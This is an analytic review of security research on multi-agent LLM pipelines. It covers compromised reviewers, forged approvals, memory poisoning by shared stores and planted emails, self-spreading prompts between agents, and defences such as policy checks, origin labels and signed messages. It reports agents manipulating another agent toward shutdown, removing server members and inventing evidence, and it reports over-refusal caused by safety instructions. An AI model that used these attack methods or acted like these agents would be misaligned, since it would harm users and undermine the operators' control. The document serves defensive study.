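In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested whether software outside a model can prevent harm when the model's verdict fails. They used four agents that worked in a fixed order. A supervisor routed each task, a researcher gathered information, a reviewer approved or rejected the proposed action, and an executor carried it out. Only the researcher and the reviewer called a language model, and both used Gemma 4 31B.

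The executor could change a database of 1,000 email records, so the researchers could observe real effects. They wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. They ran each task with three random seeds, for 180 trials per main condition.

The full defence made the executor check two things before acting:

- a signed, single-use token showing that the reviewer had approved this particular task
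- a separate policy listing which actions were allowed on which resources

In the first attack, the researchers replaced the reviewer with a routine that approved everything and signed the approvals with the real key. In the second, the reviewer was intact, but the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval, complete with a confidence score and a false account of where it came from. The results were:

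| Attack | Defence | Unsafe tasks approved | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised reviewer | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised reviewer | Token and policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval | Token and policy | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval | Token, policy and filter | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

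When the reviewer was compromised and there were no external checks, every unsafe action ran. Adding external checks stopped all of them, even though the compromised reviewer still approved everything.

The researchers built that bypass into the test. The replacement routine never called the model, so the 100% approval rate doesn't show how easily an attacker could take over a real reviewer. An executor with no checks was also bound to run whatever the routine approved. The test does show that the external checks worked as designed on a complete system with real changes at stake, even though the reviewer's approvals were worthless.

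### Forged approvals that block real work

The forged approvals in documents never caused an unsafe action, even without external checks. But they made the reviewer so suspicious that it rejected about half of the legitimate tasks.

The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% when the researchers added the token and policy is probably due to chance. Those checks come after the reviewer's decision and can only stop actions it has approved, so they can't make it approve more. The 95% interval for the lower figure is also wide, from 28.1% to 70.0%.

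When agents repair one another, wrongly blocking work is itself harmful. An attacker who wants a broken agent to stay broken may succeed with even an obvious forgery, because it can lead the reviewer to reject the genuine repair.

Safin and colleagues reduced the problem by placing a filter between the researcher agent and the reviewer. The filter was another call to the same model, instructed to remove claims that the task was already approved or needed no further review. It could not approve or block anything itself. It removed the forged claim in 97.2% of trials and cut the share of legitimate tasks that the reviewer blocked to 7.4%.

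Without the forgery, the reviewer also approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks. It had approved none before because it was generally suspicious, and it made some mistakes once it was judging tasks on their merits. The external checks stopped all the unsafe tasks it approved.

The forgeries were blatant, which made them easy to filter. A subtler message may contain nothing for the filter to remove. In 70 of the 90 runs with a shutdown in Habdank's experiment, the first shutdown came before the planted text had named any equipment. The text set out premises, such as that the agent would pass a test by showing that it recognised a rehearsal, and left the agent to work out what to do. A filter looking for forbidden requests would have found none, but a check on the shutdown command itself would still have applied.

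### Signatures compared with policy checks

Safin and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system one at a time, to find out which part of the defence was effective. They used the compromised reviewer, which held the signing key, and compared versions of the executor with no checks, the token only, the policy only, and both. The token alone gave the same result as no checks, and the policy alone gave the same result as both. The test used one seed, with 60 trials for each version.

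A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the task, and the attacker had the key. The policy checked the proposed action and the resources involved against a list, regardless of approval, and blocked anything not on it.

Signatures are still useful against an attacker without the key, who could not forge an approval, move it to another task or use it twice, though the researchers did not test this weaker attacker. Whether an attacker could realistically get the key depends on where the operator keeps it. A repairer that can read the reviewer's files can probably read the reviewer's key too.

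Safin and colleagues signed approvals with HMAC, which uses the same secret to create and check a signature, so any component that can check an approval can also forge one. With public-key signatures, the executor could hold a key that checks approvals but can't create them. This would protect the signing key if someone compromised the executor, but not if they compromised the reviewer.

The policy received only the action and the resources, so its decision could not depend on who sent the request. If the policy allows restarts of B, an attacker who can reach the executor could restart B repeatedly unless something else checks the sender. An operator therefore needs both the policy check and a sender check, along with a record of which sender may request which action.

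### Who writes the policy

The policy's protection is only as good as someone's decisions about what it allows. In the main experiment, Safin and colleagues copied the policy from the same labels they used to score tasks as safe or unsafe. A policy copied from those labels could hardly let an unsafe task through, so the 0% shows that the executor enforced the policy, but not that the policy could identify unsafe tasks without the labels.

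The researchers anticipated this objection and wrote a second policy by hand, without using the labels, that listed only the actions and resources the work required. It agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and also let no unsafe action through. This rules out the simplest kind of circularity, but the same people wrote the tasks and both policies, so they knew what kind of requests to expect. A stronger test would have one group write the policy and another write the tasks.

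The 60 tasks also involved only 13 types of action on known resources. A repairer's policy is harder to write because, as with a list of permitted settings, nobody can list in advance the repairs that unforeseen faults will need.

If the policy sends any action not on its list of permitted actions to a person, the list can start short and grow as the operator sees which refusals were mistakes. A wrong refusal delays work, but attackers can use a wrong permission until someone notices it. The policy also has to be stored where no agent can change it, or a hijacked repair agent could add an action to the list and then pass every check.

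## Memory that agents share or inherit

A sender check works on messages as they arrive. It can't help with text already in an agent's memory, because a stored entry often doesn't record who sent it. In tests for the security benchmark *AgentCanary* (2026), most agents rarely questioned their stored memories as carefully as new input. Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception, but in CIK-Bench it usually acted on false memories.

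Agents that work together also pass memory between them. There are four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can write | Who reads | Can the reader tell where an entry came from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store: one database or folder for several agents | Every connected agent | Every connected agent | Only if the store records the writer |
| Inherited copy: context that a parent passes to a new sub-agent | The parent, up to the moment it creates the sub-agent | The sub-agent | Usually not, because the user's orders and text from webpages arrive together |
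| Linked document: an address in memory that points to a text elsewhere | Anyone with editing rights, at any time | Any agent with the link | It can see the address, but not who last changed the text unless it checks |
| Notes about another agent, such as "B's backups work" | The agent that keeps them | The same agent, in later sessions | It can tell that the note is its own, but often not whether it checked the fact or took B's word for it |

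### Ten agents with one memory table

In March 2026 the software engineer Mike Zupper looked through a financial agent's memory and found a family member's nutrition goals, school timetable and video game rank among the budget data. *My Financial Agent Knew My Kid’s Rocket League Rank*, a blog post in the voice of Zupper's publicity agent, Echo, describes what had gone wrong.

Zupper ran ten OpenClaw agents on one Mac mini. One handled money, another planned meals, and another was a family member's personal assistant. All of them used a memory plugin built on the LanceDB database. After each conversation, the plugin extracted facts from the user's messages and saved them in a single table. Before each reply, it searched the whole table for entries close in meaning to the current conversation and added the best matches to the prompt. The table had no column showing which agent an entry belonged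 to, so the plugin could not exclude other agents' memories.

Of the 17 entries in an early backup, 16 came from the family member's assistant. Denying an agent every memory tool made no difference, because the plugin ran outside the tool permission system. Zupper then changed the configuration to disable the plugin, but the change didn't take full effect for two days, and by then the table held 56 entries.

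This leak was accidental, but leaks of this kind also allow prompt injection, since anyone able to chat with the family assistant could have put text into the financial agent's prompt by the same route. Access rules on a shared store can also fail. OSV's *CVE-2026-53844* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in OpenClaw's shared memory search that let callers retrieve entries their session should not have had access to.

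Zupper's fix gave each agent its own workspace and search index. Anything the agents need to share now goes through a separate server with named pools, and a list in the code sets which agents may read or write each pool. The financial agent can't read health data. The research agent, which handles a lot of outside text, can read three pools and write to none. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that a write to shared memory should keep or narrow an entry's scope, and never widen it silently.

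Even with this list, a hijacked main assistant could plant entries for every other agent on it, because each of them can read at least one pool that the main assistant can write to. Echo also concedes in the post that Zupper has no way to trace the damage. If one agent writes a false fact and another acts on it a week later, no record connects the two.

OpenClaw has since separated LanceDB memories by agent, according to its *v2026.8.1* release notes. The same release replaced QMD, the search component that Zupper had switched to, with a built-in one.

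### A keyword rule in a joke-telling sub-agent

In *When Child Inherits*, Cai and colleagues tested inherited memory with a harmless rule. They told OpenClaw's main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained a keyword. The main agent then created a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, and nobody mentioned the file to it. The researchers changed the file's contents and sent the sub-agent a message containing the keyword. The sub-agent read out the new contents.

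Because the contents were new, the sub-agent must have opened the file itself rather than repeated something from the parent's conversation. The test supports the claim that a copied rule keeps working in the copy, which is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that the inheritance is "live".

If every new sub-agent receives a full copy of the main agent's context, any hostile text in that context reaches all of the main agent's descendants. A sub-agent that starts from a short, fixed prompt receives only what that prompt includes. Hermes and Agent Zero start their sub-agents from such a prompt, but Cai and colleagues point out that this is a convention the software doesn't enforce.

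OpenClaw now describes its sub-agents as isolated by default, with each receiving a copy of its parent's conversation only if the parent requests it. That should stop the keyword from working if the hostile rule exists only in the conversation. In the version the researchers examined, however, sub-agents also received the parent's AGENTS.md, so a rule there would have reached them anyway.

### Why cleaning the parent leaves the child dirty

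A sub-agent gets no updates to what it inherited. If parent a creates child b at time t₀, then b's inherited memory is:

m(b) = m(a) as it stood at t₀

If the operator later finds a hostile rule in the parent's memory, m(a), and deletes it, the sub-agent's memory, m(b), doesn't change. Every sub-agent that started before the deletion still has the rule and can act on it, or write it into a shared file where the parent will read it again. Genuine corrections don't reach running sub-agents either, so a user who withdraws an order after a sub-agent has started can't rely on it to stop. Hermes and Agent Zero also have this problem, although they pass less to their sub-agents.

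An agent's record of a check can go out of date in the same way. Cai and colleagues gave the main agent a file containing the word "SAFE" and told it to confirm that it did and record the result in a second file. Meanwhile, a sub-agent changed the first file to "COMPROMISED". The main agent still recorded that it had verified the file as safe, and neither agent learned what the other had done.

A program can check a shared file and then act on the result after another program has changed the file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. With agents, the outdated result may also stay in memory as an established fact. A supervisor's note that another agent is healthy has the same weakness, since that agent can change a minute after the check. Such notes should at least record when the supervisor checked and what it looked at.

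### How models handle outdated conclusions

Outdated memory can do harm even without an attacker. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, measured this harm in four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. Each sub-agent had all the data it needed to solve its task. Some had only that data, some also inherited the parent's correct conclusion, and some inherited both the correct conclusion and up to 32 copies of an earlier conclusion that the parent had since corrected.

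With 32 outdated copies, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 66% to 47%, so it would have done better with no inherited memory. The smallest model neither gained nor lost accuracy. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved by 15 and 13 percentage points because they used the correct conclusion and ignored the outdated ones.

The larger models could do this only while they had both versions to compare. When the researchers removed the correct conclusion, all four models followed the outdated one in at least 69% of cases, and the largest did so in 94%. This suggests that an operator who deletes a bad entry from the parent should also send an explicit correction to any sub-agents that are still running.

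These are small models, and few real conversations repeat a mistake 32 times. But in a more realistic test, where the parent wrote its own notes, even a single outdated copy harmed the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Passing on only the correct conclusion worked best, averaging 94.8% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for full inheritance and 71.5% for a fresh start. The 94.8% is an upper limit, because Hu and Ramachandran knew which conclusion was correct and a parent agent may not.

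### Labelled segments and a log of revocations

Cai and colleagues propose one remedy for excessive inheritance and another for outdated copies. To limit inheritance, the framework would divide the parent's memory into segments, each with a sensitivity label: public, task-local or privileged. A sub-agent would receive only the segments that its role is cleared to see:

m(b) = { s in m(a) : ℓ(s) ≤ c(b) }

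Here ℓ(s) is the label of segment s and c(b) is the clearance of b's role. The keyword rule would be task-local to the main agent, so the joke-teller would never receive it.

The scheme depends on someone or something labelling each segment correctly when the parent saves it, which the researchers leave to future work. The labels also rank segments by secrecy, not trustworthiness. Text from a public webpage could be correctly labelled "public" and still contain a hostile instruction, which every sub-agent would then inherit. The scheme is therefore better suited to preventing leaks like Zupper's than to stopping prompt injection.

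To handle outdated copies, the parent and its sub-agents would share a log that they can add to but not edit. Each entry would record when a segment changed or when the parent revoked it. Before using an inherited segment, a sub-agent would check that the log contained no revocation after t₀. The sub-agent could keep its old copy after a revocation, since the copy would no longer be valid.

A revocation log works only if someone notices the bad entry. The sub-agent's copy must also keep its segment number, which is lost if the sub-agent rewrites the information in its own notes. The sub-agent then has to check the log. Because a model might skip the check or ignore the result, the researchers suggest building the check into the software that saves files. Even then, a check made during saving can't catch a later change, so anyone who relies on the saved result has to consult the log again.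 The parent controls the log, so it is little use if the parent is compromised. The researchers report no trial of either remedy.

### A constitution that an outsider could edit

In the tenth case of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash suggested that they write a constitution together for running the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing text files, and the researcher could still edit it.

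The researcher then added "holidays" to the document, days on which Ash was supposed to behave in a particular way. One called only for silly styles of speech, and another told Ash to try to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded Ash to read and follow the constitution, Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the entry, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

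Ash tried to make another agent, Flux, shut down by sending it manipulative emails. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Flux complied. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and when asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained what the constitution meant, although the researcher hadn't told it to and the document contained no such instruction.

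The initial refusals offered little protection, because the researcher could keep trying and use each refusal as a hint about what to change. An audit of Ash's memory file wouldn't have revealed anything either, because the link in it stayed the same after each edit.

An operator can close this route by having the agent store the approved text instead of a link. If the text has to stay elsewhere, ordinary software can compare its cryptographic fingerprint with that of the approved version and refuse to load it if they differ. The same safeguards work for a repairer that follows instructions on a shared wiki, where anyone with an account may be able to edit them.

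### False memories planted by email

The researcher in Ash's case spent some time winning the agent over. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a stranger could plant a false memory with a single email and no reply from the agent. An attack succeeded only if it met three conditions:

1. The agent saved the false entry to its persistent memory.
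2. Nothing in the agent's visible reply gave this away.
3. The entry changed what the agent did in a later session.

The researchers trained a language model to write the emails by practising on a local imitation of a personal agent. They then sent the emails through a real mail server in 56 test cases that the model hadn't trained on. Some agents read the email during a scheduled check with no user present, and others read it because the user had asked about new mail. The shares of attacks that met all three conditions were:

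| Model | Scheduled check | User's request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so the high rates depend on the trained attacker. A language model judged the outcomes. MiniMax saved the false entry 98.2% of the time, but its rate in the second column is low because it tended to include its private reasoning in its replies, where the user could see what had happened.

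In another test, the user also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, this cut the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still saved the false entry in 67.9% of cases, and the entry affected its later behaviour in 48.2%. Asking for the report mostly made the attack visible, so it helps only if someone reads the report and deletes the entry.

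The attack worked best during scheduled checks, when nobody is there to ask. A supervisor could review memory changes instead by comparing the agent's memory files before and after each check. Ordinary software can find the differences, and the supervisor or the operator can then ask where a new entry came from. Filtering for hostile text is less promising, since a filter designed to detect planted instructions missed 91.6% of the emails.

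Zhang and colleagues tested single agents, but the same attack could target the notes one agent keeps about another. For example, a false entry recording that the operator had already dealt with B's errors could lead a supervisor to leave B broken.

### Tying an entry's authority to its origin

If neither the agent nor a filter can recognise a false memory by reading it, the software can record where each entry came from and limit what the entry may be used for. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a system of this kind. When an agent saves an entry, software outside the model labels it according to the channel it arrived through:

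| Origin | What the entry may do |
|---|---|
| User or trusted tool | Support an action such as a payment |
| The agent's own notes | Inform the agent |
| Anything from outside | Nothing that has consequences, unless confirmed |

Text can lose its origin. An agent might read a webpage, summarise it and save the summary, which then looks like one of the agent's own notes. Louck calls this laundering. A trusted tool can also launder text by repeating what an attacker supplied. An attacker can also plant several copies of a claim so that they seem to confirm each other.

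Louck's answer is that a new entry takes the lowest trust level of anything that went into it:

trust(new entry) = min(trust of each source), where outside < agent < trusted

A summary of a webpage keeps the webpage's label, however the agent words it. If an action depends on an outside entry, such as a payment to an account number from an email, the software blocks the action until two independent trusted sources confirm the entry or the user approves that exact action.

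Louck compared this rule with other kinds of defence on eight models. The figures are the shares of attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judge entries by their content | 0% | 68% |
| Track which entry came from which | 0% | 47% |
| Bind authority to origin | 0% | 0% |

The rule also let through every legitimate action that had enough confirmation, so it did not reach 0% by blocking everything. But the 0% results follow largely from the design, because Louck assumes the software always labels the channel correctly. In a test where attackers controlled two independent trusted sources, they succeeded 67% of the time.

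The rule covers only actions with consequences, so a false memory can still affect what an agent writes. This matters for a supervisor, whose main output may be a report that another agent is healthy. Louck also leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. If a supervisor's software labelled everything from B as an agent's note, the label on B's summary of a hostile webpage would not show that the content came from outside. The text would have to keep its original label, attached by software that B can't control.

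### Origin labels in OpenClaw

OpenClaw introduced a similar scheme in version 2026.8.1. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, the memory index labels each entry's origin as owner, agent, untrusted or system. The software keeps the label in a separate database column, so text can't get the owner label just by claiming to come from the owner. Untrusted entries remain searchable, but the process that builds long-term memory excludes them. It also excludes anything from scheduled check-ins and sub-agent sessions, which should block part of the route that Zhang and colleagues used.

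The exclusion applies only to that automatic process. An agent with permission to write files can still edit MEMORY.md directly, and older entries without tracking keep their existing status. Disabling one route to memory may also just lead agents to use another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with agents whose system prompts gave them harmful goals. After the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents left those goals in shared files for a later agent to pursue.

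After an agent reads a webpage, OpenClaw treats everything the agent writes in the rest of that turn as untrusted. It does this only for tools that declare their results as coming from the network, so reading a local file doesn't trigger it. This gap matters particularly for repair, because a repairer usually reads another agent's logs and transcripts as local files. If the owner asks it to investigate a fault, its notes will apparently be labeled "agent", even if the log contained text from an outsider.

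Labels also help with deletion. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a command that removes the tracked memories from a chosen session and stops the software from importing them again. It works on one agent at a time, so an operator has to repeat it for every agent that might hold a copy, including agents that share a workspace. A report of nothing more to delete in one agent doesn't rule out copies in the others. Even when run on every agent, the command can miss paraphrases, direct edits and backups.

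## How a compromise spreads between linked agents

A hostile entry in one agent's memory is more dangerous if that agent can pass it on. A compromise spreads only when the agent that receives it can compromise another agent without further help from the attacker. Harm can travel between agents even when the compromise doesn't spread. For example, a hidden instruction on a webpage might make agent A send agent B a false sales figure. B may copy the figure into a report and mislead several people, but the instruction stays with A.

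Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an attack that influenced two agents but did not spread further. The attacker told one agent, Charlie, that it was the "onboarding buddy" of another agent, Bob, and should ask about Bob's setup. Over five messages, Bob gave Charlie its own user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and Charlie forwarded them to the attacker. Bob only answered questions and had nothing to pass to a third agent.

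*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting an agent as infected only if the hostile text survives a restart, takes effect in every new session and goes out to other agents without the attacker's help. A compromise lasts longer if it survives a restart, but it can spread without doing so, because agents can pass a message on before losing it.

### Four channels between agents

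A compromise can cross from one agent to another in four main ways:

| Channel | What crosses | What lets it take hold |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Text that one agent sends another | The receiving model follows the text |
| Files | Shared memory, linked documents, or context that a sub-agent inherits | The agent loads the text and trusts it |
| Repair actions | Changes to another agent's instructions, settings or keys | A changed setting applies automatically, though a model may refuse changed text |
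| Installed software | Skills, plugins or whole programs | The agent or its host machine runs the code |

Agents tend to change text as they pass it on. Zhang, Wei and colleagues followed an attack through several agents and found that it weakened mainly because models reworded it. But a link to a webpage or the name of a skill is short enough to be copied unchanged, and it leads each new agent to the same hostile content. Rewording also makes an attack harder to filter, because a filter that looks for the original wording misses the new versions.

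Experiments on how a compromise spreads have mostly tested messages, files and skills, so there is little direct evidence about spread through repair actions. The closest evidence comes from CIK-Bench, which measured the harm one agent did after researchers altered its files, but not whether it would alter another agent's files.

### Chains, supervisors and pairs

The same attack can spread very differently depending on which agents are connected to each other. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that these connections determine what information each agent sees and when.

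In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. If a compromise crosses each link with probability p, it crosses n links with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.8, it gets through five links 33% of the time. One refusal protects every later agent, but the last agent is often the one with the power to act, like the executor in the four-agent system that Safin and colleagues tested.

When a supervisor looks after many workers that don't talk to each other, a compromise can travel between workers only through the supervisor. Every worker is two steps from every other, however many there are, so the safety of all of them depends on whether the supervisor resists attack.

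A mutual pair limits the damage to two agents, but either can compromise the other. If the operator cleans only A, B can compromise it again.

When agents share a group chat, one post can reach all of them. If k uncompromised agents read the post and each takes up the attack with probability p, one compromised agent compromises kp more on average. The attack grows while kp is above 1. If p is 0.3, that takes at least four readers. In a chain, k is 1, so kp can't exceed 1.

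### A supervisor with ten workers

A simple model shows why the average can be misleading. A supervisor maintains ten workers, and an attacker has compromised one of them. Let a be the probability that this worker compromises the supervisor, and b the probability that a compromised supervisor then compromises each of the other nine. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the average number of further workers compromised is:

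a × 9 × b = 0.1 × 9 × 0.8 = 0.72

An average below one sounds reassuring, since a disease that infects fewer than one new person per case usually dies out. But if each worker's outcome is independent of the others, the possible results are:

| Further workers compromised | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.9% |
| 6 to 9 | 9.1% |

Nine times out of ten, the compromise stops at the first worker. Otherwise it spreads to the supervisor and then to about seven other agents. An operator may see several incidents end at a single worker only because none has reached the supervisor yet, and wrongly conclude that the arrangement contains attacks well.

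When agents run on the same model and framework, an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest, so it becomes more likely that either all or none of the workers are compromised. In the most extreme case, a compromised supervisor spreads the attack to all nine workers 80% of the time and to none 20% of the time. The average number of workers lost is still 0.72, but the overall chance of losing all nine rises from 1.3% to 8%.

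The model also assumes that 0.1 is the chance of compromising the supervisor over the whole period before someone notices the first compromise. If it is instead the chance each time the supervisor reads that worker's logs, and each reading is independent, ten readings give a 65% chance. The average then rises to 4.7 further workers compromised.

Operators can reduce either probability. The effects on the average are the same, but the effects on the worst case are not:

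| Arrangement | Chance of compromising the supervisor | Average further workers if that happens | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 7.2 | 0.72 |
| Supervisor half as easy to compromise | 5% | 7.2 | 0.36 |
| Workers half as easy to compromise | 10% | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Supervisor can only restart workers | 10% | 0 | 0 |

A supervisor that can only restart workers can disrupt but not compromise them. However, a restart can activate hostile text already planted in a worker's files. In AgentWorm, such text took effect whenever a new session loaded it.

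The zero in the last row holds only if the supervisor has no link to the workers other than restarting them. If the supervisor also sends them messages, and a hostile message has a 0.3 chance of compromising each worker, the overall average is 0.27.

### Prompts that copy themselves

The probabilities in the model are illustrative, but several experiments have measured how readily agents pass on an attack. In *Prompt Infection*, an early example, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated a chain in which the first agent read an email, PDF or webpage containing a hostile prompt, and later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, refined its answer. They compared a version of the prompt that spread by making each agent copy it to the next with a version that only made the first agent give the second an order.

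When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, attacks that didn't copy themselves often failed to get past the second agent. Self-copying attacks could compromise longer chains, but succeeded about 20% less often than when agents shared the whole conversation. With the whole conversation shared, copying raised the success rate of most attacks by about 14% for GPT-4o and roughly tripled it for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

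Copying the prompt from agent to agent was a disadvantage in long chains when the aim was to steal data. The theft required at least three agents to do different jobs, and having to copy the prompt too gave them more chances to make mistakes.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The attack reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after about five rounds and all 50 in the largest after about 11. The spread depended on which memories agents recalled. Each agent recalled only a few at a time, chosen partly by how important a model judged them to be. When the malicious prompt wasn't written to raise its importance score, agents stopped recalling it and the attack died out.

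Both models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison still shows that an attack needs to copy itself only when the agents are partly isolated from one another.

### AgentWorm on OpenClaw

Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran a more realistic test with unmodified OpenClaw agents on isolated networks. A compromised agent tried to compromise another by sharing a link, recommending a skill or sending the hostile text directly. The researchers combined these three routes with three harmful actions and five models, for 2,250 trials in all.

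The attack succeeded in 63% of all trials and in 82% of those that used a skill. It spread through as many as five agents in succession. An adapted version worked about as well on Hermes Agent, so the weakness isn't specific to OpenClaw. A compromised agent can try again and argue with a target that hesitates, so 63% may overstate how often a single message would work.

OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. But none of the public configurations the researchers examined had enabled the controls that would break the cycle. An agent that repairs others would probably need an exception to the sandbox, as it would with other forms of isolation.

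### A message that circled through six agents

Microsoft Research tested a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and transfer currency. Many had weeks of conversation history.

The researchers tested spread on only six of these agents. They sent one a message, presented as a relay game, that asked it to reveal its user's private wallet data and involve another agent. All six complied, and each chose the next target itself. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This used over 100 model calls, which the agents' users paid for.

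This is clear evidence that a compromise can spread without an attacker rewriting any agent's files. Microsoft Research describes one successful case and reports no success rate, so the evidence doesn't show how often this happens. The test group had only six members, so the platform's size is little help in estimating how far the message would have gone.

In a second test, with many more agents, the attacker got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. An agent that criticised the discussion received more downvotes than upvotes.

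Most of those 42 agents were probably repeating a falsehood, not acting under the attacker's control. But if agents wrongly agree that a healthy agent is misbehaving, that could be enough to make a supervisor carry out a harmful repair. The risk would be greater if the supervisor decided by counting how many agents agree.

Microsoft contrasts the network results, in which GPT-5 struggled, with those from an earlier simulated marketplace, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network, because the models were different too. Measuring that effect would require testing the same model in both settings.

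### Agents that refuse to pass a message on

In case 12 of *Agents of Chaos*, an agent stopped an attack of this kind at the first step. A researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to publish a fake system update on a simulated social network for agents. The update contained encoded instructions for any agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside email address and post false warnings about lost data. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised what they would do and refused to post them.

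The researcher then tried putting the instructions in an image, which the agent also rejected. Other attempts sought forbidden technical advice by using fake settings and tags to claim that the safety rules no longer applied. The agent refused more than 14 variations. Shapira and colleagues caution that other wording or later models might produce different results.

The refusal is encouraging, but the attack was easy to spot because it combined hidden text, false authority and obvious harm to other agents. An agent that refuses to forward suspicious text may still forward a harmless-looking link, as Ash did when it shared a link to its constitution.

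One agent's refusal also protects much less in a group than in a chain. It would have ended the attack if this agent had been the only route to the others, but on a social network the researcher could have asked a different agent or posted the update directly. The study didn't test whether agents that read the update would have complied.

Resistance to attacks can also spread between agents. On Microsoft's platform, one agent's statement about privacy became a top post, and other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had previously worked. This is useful, but it depends on agents learning from one another, which attackers also exploit. An attacker could post a persuasive but harmful rule in the same forum.

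### Signed messages between agents

Operators can also put controls between agents. Paul and Nandy (2026) tested four such controls in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, an ICML workshop paper. Their system had six agents that analysed financial documents, including an orchestrator and an agent that checked regulatory compliance. They wrote 14 types of attack, each with 50 variations. The agents already had instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

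Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Requiring every message to carry a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin cut this to 2.8%, but did not reduce the success rate of attacks that arrived through tools, which stayed at 43%. Filtering the text that entered and left each agent cut the success rate of tool attacks to 9.5%, but with filtering alone, attacks between agents still succeeded 31% of the time.

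Paul and Nandy's result for signatures is hard to explain. They argue that an attacker can't forge a signature by injecting instructions, but a compromised agent can sign hostile messages with its own key. For this reason, a token signed by a compromised reviewer offered no protection in Safin and colleagues' test. If Paul and Nandy inserted their hostile messages without the sender's key, their result is plausible but applies to a weaker attacker.

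The researchers also measured whether an agent stepped outside its role, but an agent that does so can't necessarily compromise another. Each success rate is the highest among three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). With all four controls in place, they report an overall success rate of 4.2%, although their figures for the separate categories average 3.2%. The experiment reasonably supports using several controls, but the exact reductions deserve little weight.

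Of the four, restricting each agent's tools has the clearest effect on spread. A hijacked agent that can only read documents can't edit another agent's files, even if it signs its requests correctly. It could still send a hostile message to one that can edit them.

### The cost of more suspicious agents

Making agents more suspicious can reduce the spread of a compromise, but it can also stop them from working together. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager and one that operated the laboratory robot.

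While the agents worked on an ordinary task, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five. It was meant to make the robot cause an explosion, so it normally had to pass between agents before it could do harm.

They tried two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to each agent's prompt. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having handled a different malicious request safely. Each kind had a passive version, which encouraged the agent to refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged it to warn the others.

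The researchers ran each defence 36 times on each of five OpenAI models. In a separate test, they measured cooperation by asking agents to follow harmless but unusual instructions:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
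| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented about half of the explosions but made agents refuse many harmless requests. With active instructions, one version of GPT-4o avoided every explosion, but it accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. The vaccines barely reduced cooperation. Agents given the active vaccine cooperated much more than those given the instructions, and they were also slightly safer, though that difference is too small to be reliable.

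The averages hide differences between models. Both kinds of instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, and the passive vaccine did not make GPT-4o mini safer. The attacks were simple, all the models are now old, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation.

This measure matters for repair, however, because a request to fix an unforeseen fault is often unusual but harmless. An operator who adds a warning to every agent's instructions should therefore test whether genuine repairs still go through. A vaccine, like the defences tested in CIK-Bench, is only text, so a repairer with write access could delete it.

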